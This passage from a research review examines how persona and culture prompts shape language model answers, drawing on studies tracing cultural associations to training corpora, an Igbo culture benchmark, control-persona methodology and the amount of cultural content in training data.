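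In simulated forum comments, the scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health. Narrower topics reduced the exaggeration. The model apparently relies more on the identity label when the prompt gives little detail about the subject, so a more detailed question may reduce exaggeration even with the same persona.

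All the texts in this comparison came from GPT-4, so the score doesn't show whether real members of the group would also have brought up their identity. It can also miss stereotypes. The woman persona scored low, yet when given no topic, GPT-4 had her praise her new vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues therefore present the measure as a test for one kind of failure, not as a general check on quality.

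### Members' views and outsiders' views

Zhong and colleagues took their group centres from members' own survey answers, so a model close to the centre was at least close to what members say. In free text, the typical view that a model returns may be an outsider's idea of the group. In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025) compared personas with group members and with people imitating members.

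The study by Wang and colleagues covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. For each identity and question, the researchers collected 100 answers from each source. They told the models to speak from the perspective of, say, "a Black woman living in America". They removed words that named the identity, so that repeating the label alone couldn't make a model's answers resemble an outsider's. They measured similarity in six ways, using shared words, sentence meaning, and ratings of each answer on a five-point scale.

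Personas of other groups, not just people with impaired vision, also sounded like imitations. On the question of what life is like in American society, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On political questions, the counts out of 48 were 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. The comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same answers, and a count of significant results doesn't measure how large the differences were. But chance alone would produce only one or two such results in 48.

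Wang and colleagues suspect that the groups most affected are those that outsiders mention more often than members do. Outsiders often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. White Americans tend to treat being White as the norm, so they seldom mention it, and text that does mention it often comes from other people.

The result for White people matters most for the question of missing values. White Americans have surely written a large share of the English text on the web, so their views can't be missing from the training data. The models had learned those views, but the label "White person" led them to draw on text that mentions whiteness instead of text by White authors. A similar mismatch may partly explain why naming Finland moved GPT-4o's answers away from those of real Finns, who presumably don't mention their nationality much when they write for each other.

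If the problem lies in the label, a different cue might lead the model to draw on members' own writing. Web pages state an author's name far more often than the author's race, so Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names that are distinctive of the group, such as Darnell Pierre. The answers for Black men and Black women often moved closer to those of members but still differed from them, and there were exceptions, including Black men on Llama-2. Names made less difference for White men and women. This suggests that the models contained more of Black Americans' own perspective than the label brought out. Names can't replace every label, however, since no name indicates that its owner is blind or belongs to Generation Z.

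On nearly every measure, all four models also gave less varied answers than the members of each group did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five rating-scale points across 100 answers. The non-binary personas repeatedly described the hardship of having their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant said he uses both "he" and "they" and found the matter complicated.

Wang and colleagues tried to restore the variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 used words as varied as people's, but its responses had become nonsensical and their meanings were still less varied than people's.

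## Tracing cultural associations to training documents

Wang and colleagues suspected that the label "White person" led models to text by other people, but they couldn't check because outside researchers had no way to search the models' training text. Researchers can search the training text of a few open models, such as OLMo-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI released together with Dolma, its pretraining corpus of about three trillion tokens. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used tools that count and retrieve Dolma's documents to investigate why the model linked particular foods and clothes with 110 cultures. The model usually named something generic, such as chicken or a T-shirt.

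The prompts were unfinished sentences about a neighbour, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, she probably likes to eat" or, for clothing, ones ending in "is probably wearing". These prompts work like a country label, but in the third person. OLMo-7B had no post-training, so its completions reflect pretraining alone.

For each culture and topic, Li and colleagues sampled 300 completions, 100 each with "he", "she" and "my neighbor". A second model, Llama-3-70B, then extracted 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments from the completions.

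### When a document links an item to a culture

A document that mentions both Japan and miso soup may have nothing to say about Japanese food. It could be a list of 50 national dishes, or a long travel diary in which the two words are pages apart. Li and colleagues therefore checked how much of the document concerned the culture and how close together the two terms were. For the first check they compared mentions of the culture with mentions of all other cultures:

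signal-to-noise ratio = log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of other cultures)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the ratio is 0 or more, the culture is mentioned at least as often as all the others combined. The document then counts if the item and the culture's name appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is the most text OLMo-7B can process at once. If the ratio is between −1 and 0, they must be no more than two sentences apart. If it is below −1, the document doesn't count.

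| Mentions of Japan | Mentions of other cultures | Ratio | Does the document link miso soup to Japan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1.00 | Yes, if the terms are within 2,048 tokens |
| 3 | 5 | −0.74 | Only if they are within two sentences |
| 1 | 4 | −2.00 | No |

The next step turns these documents into a score for each culture that the model had paired with the item:

contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture / all documents containing the item

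Roast turkey's scores are fairly similar across cultures, while biryani's score is much higher for India than for any other culture. To separate the two patterns, Li and colleagues calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a culture's score exceeds the average for that item. They classified an item as memorised for a culture if the culture's z-score was at least 2.6. When the model had generated an item for five cultures or fewer, they picked the culture with the highest contribution score, provided that score was above 1/110.

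As a check on the classification, 257 US residents born in eight of the countries judged whether items were emblematic of their culture. The classification agreed with them well for clothing (an F1 score of 0.845, where 1 is perfect) and less well for food (0.670). Some of the disagreement is reasonable. For example, the method classified business suits as memorised for Japan, where many people wear them but few would call them emblematic.

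The threshold makes it hard for items that several cultures share to count as memorised. The highest possible z-score among n scores is √(n − 1), which is 2.45 for seven cultures, so an item that the model generated for six or seven cultures can't pass. Two cultures with equally strong links to an item can both pass only if the model generated it for at least 16 cultures. The hijab counted as memorised for Iran but not for Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Pakistan, Indonesia or Egypt, although many women in all five countries wear one.

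### Four kinds of association

Li and colleagues identified three more kinds of association among items that didn't pass the test for a culture. A diffuse item is one the model generated for at least half of the 110 cultures. A borrowed item (they call this cross-culture generalisation) is memorised for one culture but generated for another. A weak generalisation is a vaguer item that seems to derive from a more specific one, as "robe" might from "kimono".

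| Kind | Example | Share of food responses | Share of clothing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Miso soup for Japan | 4% | 1% |
| Diffuse | T-shirt for almost anyone | 79% | 91% |
| Borrowed | Kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Weak generalisation | "Long top", from the Indian salwar | 5% | 3% |

The model looks much better if distinct items are counted instead of responses. By that count, 46 percent of the foods and 26 percent of the garments were memorised for some culture, and only 98 foods and 110 garments were diffuse. But the model kept repeating the diffuse ones, and a benchmark that tested only whether a model can ever name a culture's dishes would miss this repetition.

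The evidence for weak generalisation is the thinnest. Li and colleagues had an instruction-tuned version of OLMo define each memorised item, then looked for leftover items whose words overlapped with the definitions. Under this method, "gown" counts as a generalisation from the Vietnamese ao dai, but a model could easily have learned the word from English novels.

For borrowed items, the researchers looked for topics in documents that mention both cultures and the item. Documents on the hijab, Iran and Saudi Arabia were largely about politics and women's rights, and those on the kimono, Japan and South Korea were about fashion and art. This suggests that a shared topic helps an item spread from one culture to another. However, the keywords for the kimono, Japan and El Salvador included "martial", "dell" and "laptop", so some of the overlap looks accidental.

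### Document counts and what the model produced

Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorised food but only 45 had a memorised garment. On average, a culture had about 11 memorised foods and two memorised garments. Cultures that appeared in more Dolma documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Li and colleagues explain this with earlier evidence that models forget a fact during pretraining unless it recurs often enough.

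However, part of this correlation comes from the method itself. The contribution score divides by the number of documents about an item, not the number about the culture, so well-documented cultures tend to score higher on items that several cultures share. Suppose a dish appears in 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 link it to India and 100 to Bangladesh. India's score is ten times higher, even if the dish appears in most of Dolma's few documents about Bangladesh and only a small share of its many documents about India.

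The frequency of the items also matters. Almost all the diffuse garments were at least 1,000 times as common in Dolma as the memorised ones, on average, and the larger this gap was, the more cultures the model generated the garment for. The correlation was 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food. A model that picks likely words will produce "shirt" far more often than "yukata", even if it has learned what a yukata is.

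That would explain why even well-documented cultures got mostly generic answers. More than 60 percent of the food responses for China, India and Japan were diffuse. For American clothing the figure was nearly 96 percent, although the United States is among the most frequently mentioned countries in Dolma. The model associates jeans with so many other cultures that they can hardly count as distinctively American. American authors also have little reason to mention that someone's jeans are American.

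Borrowing mostly ran from well-documented cultures to poorly documented ones. The more documents Dolma had about a culture's food or clothing, the more often that culture's memorised items appeared in answers about other cultures (correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). Answers about cultures with fewer food documents also borrowed more food from other cultures (−0.52), but for clothing there was almost no correlation (−0.10).

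### What a label returns when the corpus is thin

Memorised food made up about 42 percent of the responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad and Tobago, which ranked 101st of the 110 cultures by document count. The clothing responses for Yemen included no memorised items. About 21 percent of them contained another culture's garments, and most of the rest were diffuse.

These failures differ from stereotyping as people usually understand it. A model needs to have learned something about Yemen before it can produce a caricature of a Yemeni. When it hasn't, adding "from Yemen" to a prompt tends to produce a persona from nowhere in particular or from a better-documented country. Such a persona could pass a test for offensive stereotypes. The same thing might happen with norms, where the models in the 90-society study gave estimates that were too close together.

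The four categories describe how an answer relates to the corpus, not whether it is true. Generic answers aren't necessarily wrong. Most Japanese people aren't wearing a kimono at any given moment, and a neighbour of someone writing in English may well live in Ohio. Li and colleagues call diffuse items undesirable because they are uninformative, but a response full of kimonos would be less accurate. Similarly, a Pakistani who eats biryani would not accept that it is borrowed from India.

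The categories also don't distinguish items by who wrote the source documents. A memorised item counts the same whether it comes from Mexican cooks or from American restaurant reviews.

Li and colleagues repeated two of the correlations on a newer version of the model, OLMo-7B-0424, and got similar results, though the correlation for memorised items covered only ten cultures. Both versions are small and old. A larger model may need fewer documents to learn an association, so the number of cultures with no memorised items could be lower today.

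Even for small models, a fact's rarity doesn't fully predict whether the model will know it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also used Dolma and found that OLMo recalled common facts more reliably than rare ones across 12 languages. But in many languages it still got a substantial number of rare facts right, mainly by transferring them from other languages. More text doesn't always help, either. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), models answering questions in Arabic and English did best on names, foods and other cultural terms of medium frequency, and had trouble with both the rarest and the most common. The study estimated frequency from a public web corpus because the models' developers hadn't released their training data.

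### From food to political opinions

Values are harder to trace than dishes. A search tool can find the word "biryani", but a document can express distrust of the courts without using any particular phrase. Researchers have therefore used language models to read samples of documents and judge which side each one takes.

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared eight models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those expressed in five corpora, including Dolma, and in a survey of the American public. The cases covered matters such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. The researchers used keywords to retrieve documents on each case from the corpora, and had Llama-3-70B score each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5. They asked the models for their own opinions 30 times per case.

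The opinions of two OLMo models correlated with those in Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither model correlated significantly with the survey respondents, and for both, the correlation with Dolma was significantly stronger. This is decent evidence that a model's default opinions resemble its training text more than they resemble a population's opinions. But the OLMo models also correlated with two corpora they weren't trained on, and so did GPT-4o, whose training text is unknown. The corpora seem to lean in similar directions, so the result can't show that Dolma in particular shaped OLMo's opinions.

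Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tried to get around this by choosing three model families with separate corpora. They now include OLMo 3, a much newer model than the one Li and colleagues used. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting guides, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week, and these gave a position on each of eight policy issues. For the training text, they sampled documents, picked out those with a political leaning and calculated

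stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

The models' positions correlated with those of their own training text at 0.88 on average, and the correlation was already strong in the OLMo 3 and Falcon2 base models. The third base model, Pythia, gave many invalid answers, and its correlation of 0.66 was not significant.

Each correlation behind the 0.88 average uses only eight points, one per issue, so the average isn't conclusive. The four pretraining corpora also correlated with one another at 0.96, so Falcon2 would probably have matched OLMo's corpus about as well as its own. Comparing separate corpora doesn't help much if the text in all of them supports environmental protection and opposes restrictive migration policy. Ceron and colleagues say that the link is an association and doesn't show that changing the text would change the model.

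Neither study gave the models a persona, so their findings concern the default behavior that a persona prompt is supposed to correct. They don't show which training text influences a model's answers when it is prompted to respond as a Jordanian.

### Moral reasoning in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying culture by varying the language of their prompts. They gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They traced the answers of one model, OLMo-2-32B, with OLMoTrace, which finds word sequences in a model's output that also appear in its training text.

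Only about 3 percent of the words in the English answers were part of such a match, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. The matching documents were mostly in the language of the answer (97 percent for English, 89 percent for Chinese, 85 percent for Spanish), and for English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian they mostly came from the corresponding part of the world. But in a set of dilemmas, the values that people from each language community reported holding seldom predicted the models' choices. For example, how much people cared about preventing harm had no significant link with the models' choices in any of the six languages.

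Farid and colleagues conclude that a model can draw on local sources without adopting local morals. This is plausible and fits the finding that prompting in a country's language did less than naming the culture, but the tracing provides only limited support for it. A Chinese sentence can only match text that contains the same Chinese words, so the matching documents will almost always be in Chinese. A matching phrase also doesn't show where a moral judgment came from, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge. Their main evidence that the reasoning is alike across languages, with utilitarian arguments dominant in all but Hindi, comes from a different model, Qwen-3.5-27B, whose training text they didn't trace.

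### Adding documents and measuring the change

Researchers can test whether some text affects a model by training the model on it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues did this with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated.

They first looked for such material in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, by comparing five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. They then continued pretraining Llama-2-13B on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answer to a political question in Chinese was, nearly 80 percent of the time, more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect spread to other languages and was largest in those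 with similar writing systems.

This is much stronger evidence of causation than any of the correlations. It doesn't show what the same 6,400 documents would do if they were scattered through an ordinary corpus, because training on them last and all together may give them unusual weight. The commercial models that Waight and colleagues tested behaved in a way consistent with the experiment. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable than the English one in 75 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the models' answers were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

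Replacing foreigners' descriptions of a country with text from the country itself may not teach a model what residents think. Where the state controls the press, much of the local text about politics may be the government's account of public opinion. A model trained on it could sound like an insider when given a persona prompt and still misreport what residents would say in a survey.

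## Personas and knowledge of Igbo culture

A persona prompt can raise a model's score on a culture test even when it contains no facts about the culture. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), a short description of an Igbo person raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by an average of 10.4 points. Similar descriptions lowered the accuracy of AfriqueQwen 14B, which had extra training on African languages, by 5.5 points. Igbo has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria, but they pass on much of their culture orally, so models have had little text to learn it from.

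### How the test was built

Uzor and colleagues wrote 296 questions from Igbo community sources instead of web pages, so that models were less likely to have seen them already. The questions cover food, festivals and religion, family, proverbs, etiquette and funerals. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. An Igbo linguist and other native speakers checked the questions for accuracy and wording, and revised or removed any they couldn't agree on.

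Each question has four options, and each wrong one represents a particular misunderstanding. Of the 888 wrong options, 292 rest on Western assumptions, 256 are superficial, 174 substitute a custom of the Yoruba or Hausa (two other large Nigerian peoples), and 166 rely on a general African stereotype.

The eight models answered every question in three versions: entirely in English, with an English instruction and an Igbo question, and entirely in Igbo. The researchers compared each model's answers with and without a persona across the resulting 888 combinations of question and version. They call Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini frontier models, though both were available by early 2025. The other six models are open. According to *AfriqueLLM* (2026), AfriqueQwen 14B scored 50.0 percent on a general-knowledge test in Igbo, compared with 35.6 percent for Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model of the same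 size.

The ten personas combined five roles (a teenage boy, a married woman, a married man, a widowed woman and a professor) with two Igbo states, Imo and Ebonyi. Each prompt gave the person's sex, marital status, education and social class, and said the person had always lived within Igbo culture, but it didn't describe any Igbo custom or belief. It told the model to convince readers that the answer came from real cultural knowledge, and not to fall back on general Nigerian or African answers.

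### Gains and losses

| Model | No persona | Average with personas | Change in points | Personas with a significant effect | Gap between best and worst role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.2% | 98.3% | +0.1 | 0 of 10 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 93.3% | +1.6 | 7 of 10 | 0.8 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% | −5.5 | 10 of 10 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6% | 89.9% | +0.3 | 0 of 10 | 0.9 |
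| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5% | 78.6% | −2.9 | 9 of 10 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 71.6% | 71.8% | +0.2 | 0 of 10 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 70.2% | +10.4 | 10 of 10 | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.9% | 37.4% | −8.5 | 10 of 10 | 3.0 |

To decide which effects were significant, Uzor and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the answers that changed between right and wrong:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

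Here b is the number of answers that were right only without the persona, and c the number that were right only with it. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. If a persona changed 150 of the 888 answers from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong, accuracy would rise by 13 points and χ² would be about 70, close to the highest value for Llama 3.1 8B. The test treats the 888 pairs as independent, although they are 296 questions in three versions. The researchers also did not correct for running many tests, so the smaller effects are less certain than the counts in the table suggest.

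A change in accuracy may have nothing to do with culture. GPT-OSS 20B often reached its output limit while still reasoning and returned nothing, which counted as a wrong answer. When it did answer, it was right 97 percent of the time, so its 8.5-point drop with a persona was probably due to more empty responses. The larger GPT-OSS model had the same problem until the researchers reran the empty items with a higher limit, after which personas made almost no difference to its accuracy.

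Shuffling the order of the options also lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy. The test statistic implies a drop of at least two points, which is more than the 1.6 points the model gained from personas.

### Careful answering or cultural knowledge

Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, 12.8 points, from the professor persona. But earning a doctorate is unlikely to teach someone about kola nuts, and even the widowed woman, the least helpful persona for this model, raised its score by about eight points. Most of the gain from the professor persona must therefore come from something that the personas had in common. The professor was the worst of the five personas for AfriqueQwen 14B and Llama 3 8B Lite.

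Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 4* that expert personas also did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, while personas such as a layperson or a toddler often reduced it. The level of ability a role implies can thus affect a model's answers on subjects unrelated to culture.

Llama 3.1 8B's results by language are also evidence against the idea that the persona added cultural knowledge. Across all conditions, the model answered 96.3 percent of the English questions correctly, so a persona could hardly have raised its English score much. Uzor and colleagues don't give the gain for each language, but if the English score stayed the same, average accuracy on the two versions with Igbo questions must have risen from about 42 to 57 percent. Those versions used the same 296 questions as the English one, so the model could already pick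 most of the right answers when it read the questions in English. The persona probably helped it read the Igbo questions, follow the instructions or choose more consistently.

Uzor and colleagues similarly conclude that the persona made the model answer more carefully. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding a plain instruction to take care. Another possible explanation is that the prompt warns against general Nigerian or African answers, which could help the model rule out two of the four kinds of wrong option. Those two kinds make up 38 percent of the wrong options. A model guessing at random from four options has a 25 percent chance of being right, which rises to 50 percent if it can first eliminate two wrong ones.

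The losses are also hard to explain in terms of knowledge. AfriqueQwen 14B had the same weights in every condition, so its knowledge of the Igbo was unchanged when its accuracy fell. Uzor and colleagues suggest that its Africa-specific training suited it to direct questions without a persona. If personas mainly brought out cultural knowledge, a model trained further on African languages should have been among those that benefited most.

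### Accuracy gains from personas without a culture

Personas with no cultural content can have effects just as large. In *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave four models 36 personas in 12 categories, including gender, disability, body size, education and income. The models judged whether behaviour was acceptable in a named country or region. The place appeared only in the question, so the right answer was the same for every persona.

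The personas were tested on two collections of norms. NormAd has about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries, and the model answers yes, no or neutral to each. EtiCor has about 36,000 statements about etiquette in five regions, which the model answers with yes or no. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the personas, averaged over three wordings of the prompt.

| Persona | GPT-4o mini, NormAd | Gemma2-27B, NormAd | GPT-4o mini, EtiCor | Gemma2-27B, EtiCor |
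|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 57.5 | 73.6 | 55.0 |
| Thin person | 57.8 | 57.0 | 73.7 | 65.7 |
| Fat person | 54.6 | 54.1 | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Able-bodied person | 56.3 | 54.4 | 73.4 | 64.2 |
| Physically disabled person | 50.7 | 54.3 | 71.2 | 63.5 |
| Woman | 56.7 | 58.1 | 73.0 | 66.6 |
| Man | 57.7 | 53.8 | 73.3 | 65.0 |
| Well-travelled person | 58.3 | 60.0 | 74.6 | 68.5 |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that models interpret norms more accurately with socially favoured personas, such as thin, attractive or able-bodied people. For example, GPT-4o mini scored 5.6 points higher on NormAd with an able-bodied persona than with a disabled one, and refusals can't explain the gap because the model never refused to answer. But the pattern has many exceptions. Gemma2 was more accurate with female personas than with male ones, while GPT-4o mini was less accurate with them. Gemma2 was also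 more accurate on EtiCor with a low-income persona than with a high-income one. The researchers tested only selected pairs for significance, mostly ones that had already shown large differences.

The most useful comparison for the Igbo result is Gemma2's accuracy on EtiCor with and without personas. Personas raised it by 11 points on average, slightly more than Llama 3.1 8B gained from the Igbo personas. Every persona helped by at least 8.5 points, including the thin and fat personas, which contain no information about table manners in Latin America.

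Mistral-7B's score on the same test rose even more, from 12.5 to 35.6 percent. Guessing between yes and no would give about 50 percent, so many of its responses were probably unusable. The personas may only have made it answer in the required form more often.

### Control personas

A comparison between a cultural persona and no persona therefore can't show that the cultural content caused a gain. It also needs a control persona that has no cultural content but resembles the cultural one in other respects. The relevant difference is then

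effect of cultural content = accuracy with cultural persona − accuracy with control persona

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time without a persona, 68 percent with the control and 70 percent with an Igbo persona. Only two points of the ten-point gain could come from the Igbo content. Even those two points would not be evidence of new knowledge, since the words "from Imo State" may have led the model to use something it had already learned.

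For the test by Uzor and colleagues, a good control would keep the role, the length and the request to be convincing, but leave out the references to the Igbo and Nigeria. It shouldn't replace them with references to Ohio, because an American persona might lead the model toward the Western options and make the Igbo persona look better than it is. A separate prompt should keep only the warning against general African answers, to measure how much that warning helps the model eliminate options. The version entirely in Igbo would need a control in Igbo, because extra Igbo text might help the model by itself.

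Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) had already argued for such controls in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*. They gave four models culturally relevant and irrelevant cues, on tests where culture should matter and tests where it shouldn't. Both kinds of cue significantly changed the answers on both kinds of test in every model except GPT-4. They compare this to a placebo effect, in which arbitrary words in the prompt change the answers.

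Persona effects aren't necessarily all placebos. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) compared demographic details with irrelevant information in rating tasks. Demographic details changed the ratings more systematically, although some of the changes from irrelevant information were larger. Country labels on value surveys also move answers in particular directions, which random disturbance wouldn't do. As a useful control for such surveys, Abels and colleagues told the model to answer as a human respondent without naming a country. A control matters more on a knowledge test, however, because a score that only counts right answers doesn't show the direction of a change.

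### Explaining an answer without options

Multiple choice also makes the models seem to know far more about Igbo culture than they can explain. Uzor and colleagues asked the models 59 of the questions again without the options, this time for an explanation in two to four sentences. An Igbo linguist scored the 1,415 usable responses from 0 to 2 on accuracy, depth, language and fit to the situation. GPT-4o mini had chosen the right option on these questions 87.0 percent of the time, but only 2.3 percent of its explanations were fully accurate. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2 and 26.0 percent. No other model gave fully accurate explanations more than 4.5 percent of the time.

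Some of this gap is expected, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. The wrong options may also have been easy to eliminate. One question concerns a proverb about sharing with the extended family before the nuclear family. In its Western option, everyone must get strictly equal portions, regardless of family hierarchy, for the sake of "absolute egalitarianism". Someone who had never heard the proverb might reject this option because it is so extreme.

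The scoring may also have been very strict. The averages imply that about 170 of GPT-4o mini's 177 explanations got 0 for accuracy and only about three got 1, the score for a partly accurate or superficial answer. The linguist had instructions to give the lower score when in doubt. Every response also got the same score for accuracy and depth, so none counted as accurate but thin. An accurate explanation can still be thin, even if depth is impossible without accuracy, as Uzor and colleagues argue. The exact percentages are uncertain because there was only one rater, though the scoring would have to be extremely strict to reduce 87 percent to 2.3 percent.

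Having another model do the scoring is not a good solution. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged the other seven models, gave them an average of 0.57 for accuracy, while the linguist gave them 0.05. Their scores for language quality were close, so a model may score fluency reliably but cultural accuracy poorly.

For most of the models, explanations were no more accurate in English than in Igbo, so weak Igbo can't be the main reason the explanations were so poor. The exception was Gemini, whose average accuracy score rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when the instruction and the question were both in Igbo. This suggests that Gemini had some knowledge it didn't express in English.

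Uzor and colleagues didn't try the personas on these questions. That would have been a better test of whether personas bring out cultural knowledge, because there are no wrong options to eliminate and nearly every model had room to improve. A gain over a control persona would suggest that the model had knowledge it wasn't expressing. Without a gain, the knowledge might be missing, in which case the developer would have to put it in the prompt.

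Even perfect explanations wouldn't show that a model shares Igbo values or applies them. A model could correctly explain the proverb about sharing and still advise an Igbo user to put spouse and children first. The test also excludes questions with more than one defensible answer, including those on which regions differ. This makes scoring easier but leaves out matters on which Igbo people disagree. It also makes the right option the same for Imo and Ebonyi, so the differences between the two states' personas, at most 0.6 points, can't show whether the models know how the states differ.

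## Missing from the training data, or learned and not expressed

GPT-4o mini's poor explanations of Igbo culture could mean that it had learned too little about the Igbo, or that it didn't express what it had learned. A persona prompt can help only in the second case.

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argue in *The Culture Funnel* (2026) that developers are too quick to assume models already have the cultural knowledge. They tagged 5.6 million samples from ten datasets to see how much cultural content models get at each stage of training.

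### Cultural content at each training stage

The language model Command A tagged the samples. It counted a sample as cultural if it concerned customs, values, social behaviour or stereotypes, or if it referred to a culture more loosely, as an arithmetic problem about the cost of a wedding in rupees does.

| Dataset | Training stage | Samples tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
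| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 62,000 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 110,000 | 0.8% |

The share of cultural content drops steeply after pretraining, but it is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data. Sahu and colleagues describe the decline as consistent and say that the preference data contain even less cultural content than the instruction data, which is true only of the number of cultural samples (about 11,000 against 182,000). Most of the difference in share comes from mathematics, which makes up 42 percent of the Dolci instruction sample and 4 percent of the UltraFeedback preference data. Without the mathematics, both shares would be between 18 and 19 percent.

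Sahu and colleagues partly attribute the drop after pretraining to the growing emphasis on technical subjects. But if Dolci covered subjects in the same proportions as CulturaX, its cultural share would still be only about 26 percent, so most of the drop occurs within subjects. Sample length may explain some of this. The tagger read whole web pages from CulturaX but only the users' prompts from the other three datasets, and a long page is much more likely to mention a culture than a one-line request.

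Tagging only the prompts could also miss cultural content in the replies. A request for a wedding speech would not be tagged as cultural, but the reply may assume a best man and a white dress. Post-training could therefore teach a model a good deal of one culture through examples that never name it.

The tags are not very reliable. Three native speakers per language checked 100 prompts, and Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement among the annotators on the cultural tags ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. The model's agreement with their majority ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Some of the disagreement may be about the type of cultural content, because the annotators chose from several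 types. Errors like these are unlikely to explain the difference between 65 and 0.8 percent, but they could easily explain the one between 12 and 18 percent. The checked prompts came from a separate crowdsourced dataset, so the check is weak evidence of how reliable the tags on web pages are.

The cultural content is also geographically uneven. India is the most frequent location in both CulturaX and Dolci. The 50 most frequent locations in CulturaX are nearly all in Asia and Europe, with only one each from South America, Africa and North America. The sampling probably exaggerates this pattern, because Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from every other language, which favours countries with a language of their own over the many that share Spanish or French. But coverage is uneven within languages too. Among the Spanish documents the tagger linked to a place, 32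 percent concerned Spain and 13 percent Mexico, which has more than twice Spain's population.

Some post-training datasets have high cultural shares. The share was 68 percent in Aya, a dataset of instructions written by volunteers around the world, and 50 percent in PRISM. But both are much smaller than the main instruction set.

### Training on cultural data and cultural labels

If a lack of cultural data in post-training causes the problem, adding more should help. Sahu and colleagues tested this on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated part of Dolci into the model's other languages, which gave them 3.1 million samples. They then trained the finished assistant further on the 15 percent of these samples that the tagger had marked as cultural.

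In a second trial, the researchers started from the pretrained model and used all 3.1 million samples, adding short markers for the subject, task, country and type of cultural content. They put the markers at the end of the prompt and the start of the reply. To encourage the model to learn the markers, they randomly removed many of them during training, including all the prompt markers from half the samples.

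| Benchmark | What it tests | Change from training on the cultural subset | Change from adding markers to the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Social norms | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | Everyday cultural knowledge | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| MGSM | Mathematics | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU | General knowledge | −1.6 | +2.3 |

(Changes are in percentage points. The comparison for the markers is the same training without them.)

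Training on the cultural subset barely helped and made the model worse at mathematics. The markers raised the score on NormAd, the collection of stories about social norms that Kamruzzaman and colleagues used, but slightly lowered the score on cultural knowledge. Since the markers added labels but no new documents, the model probably didn't gain much cultural content. It more likely learned to identify the country and the kind of question before answering, and so made better use of the content it already had. This explanation supports the assumption that Sahu and colleagues criticise.

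The eight-point gain also depends on how the model answered. The markers produced it when the model answered NormAd's questions in several languages without reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, they lowered its score by 3.9 points. In English, they raised the score by 2.8 points without reasoning and lowered it by 3.7 with reasoning. All of these results come from single runs.

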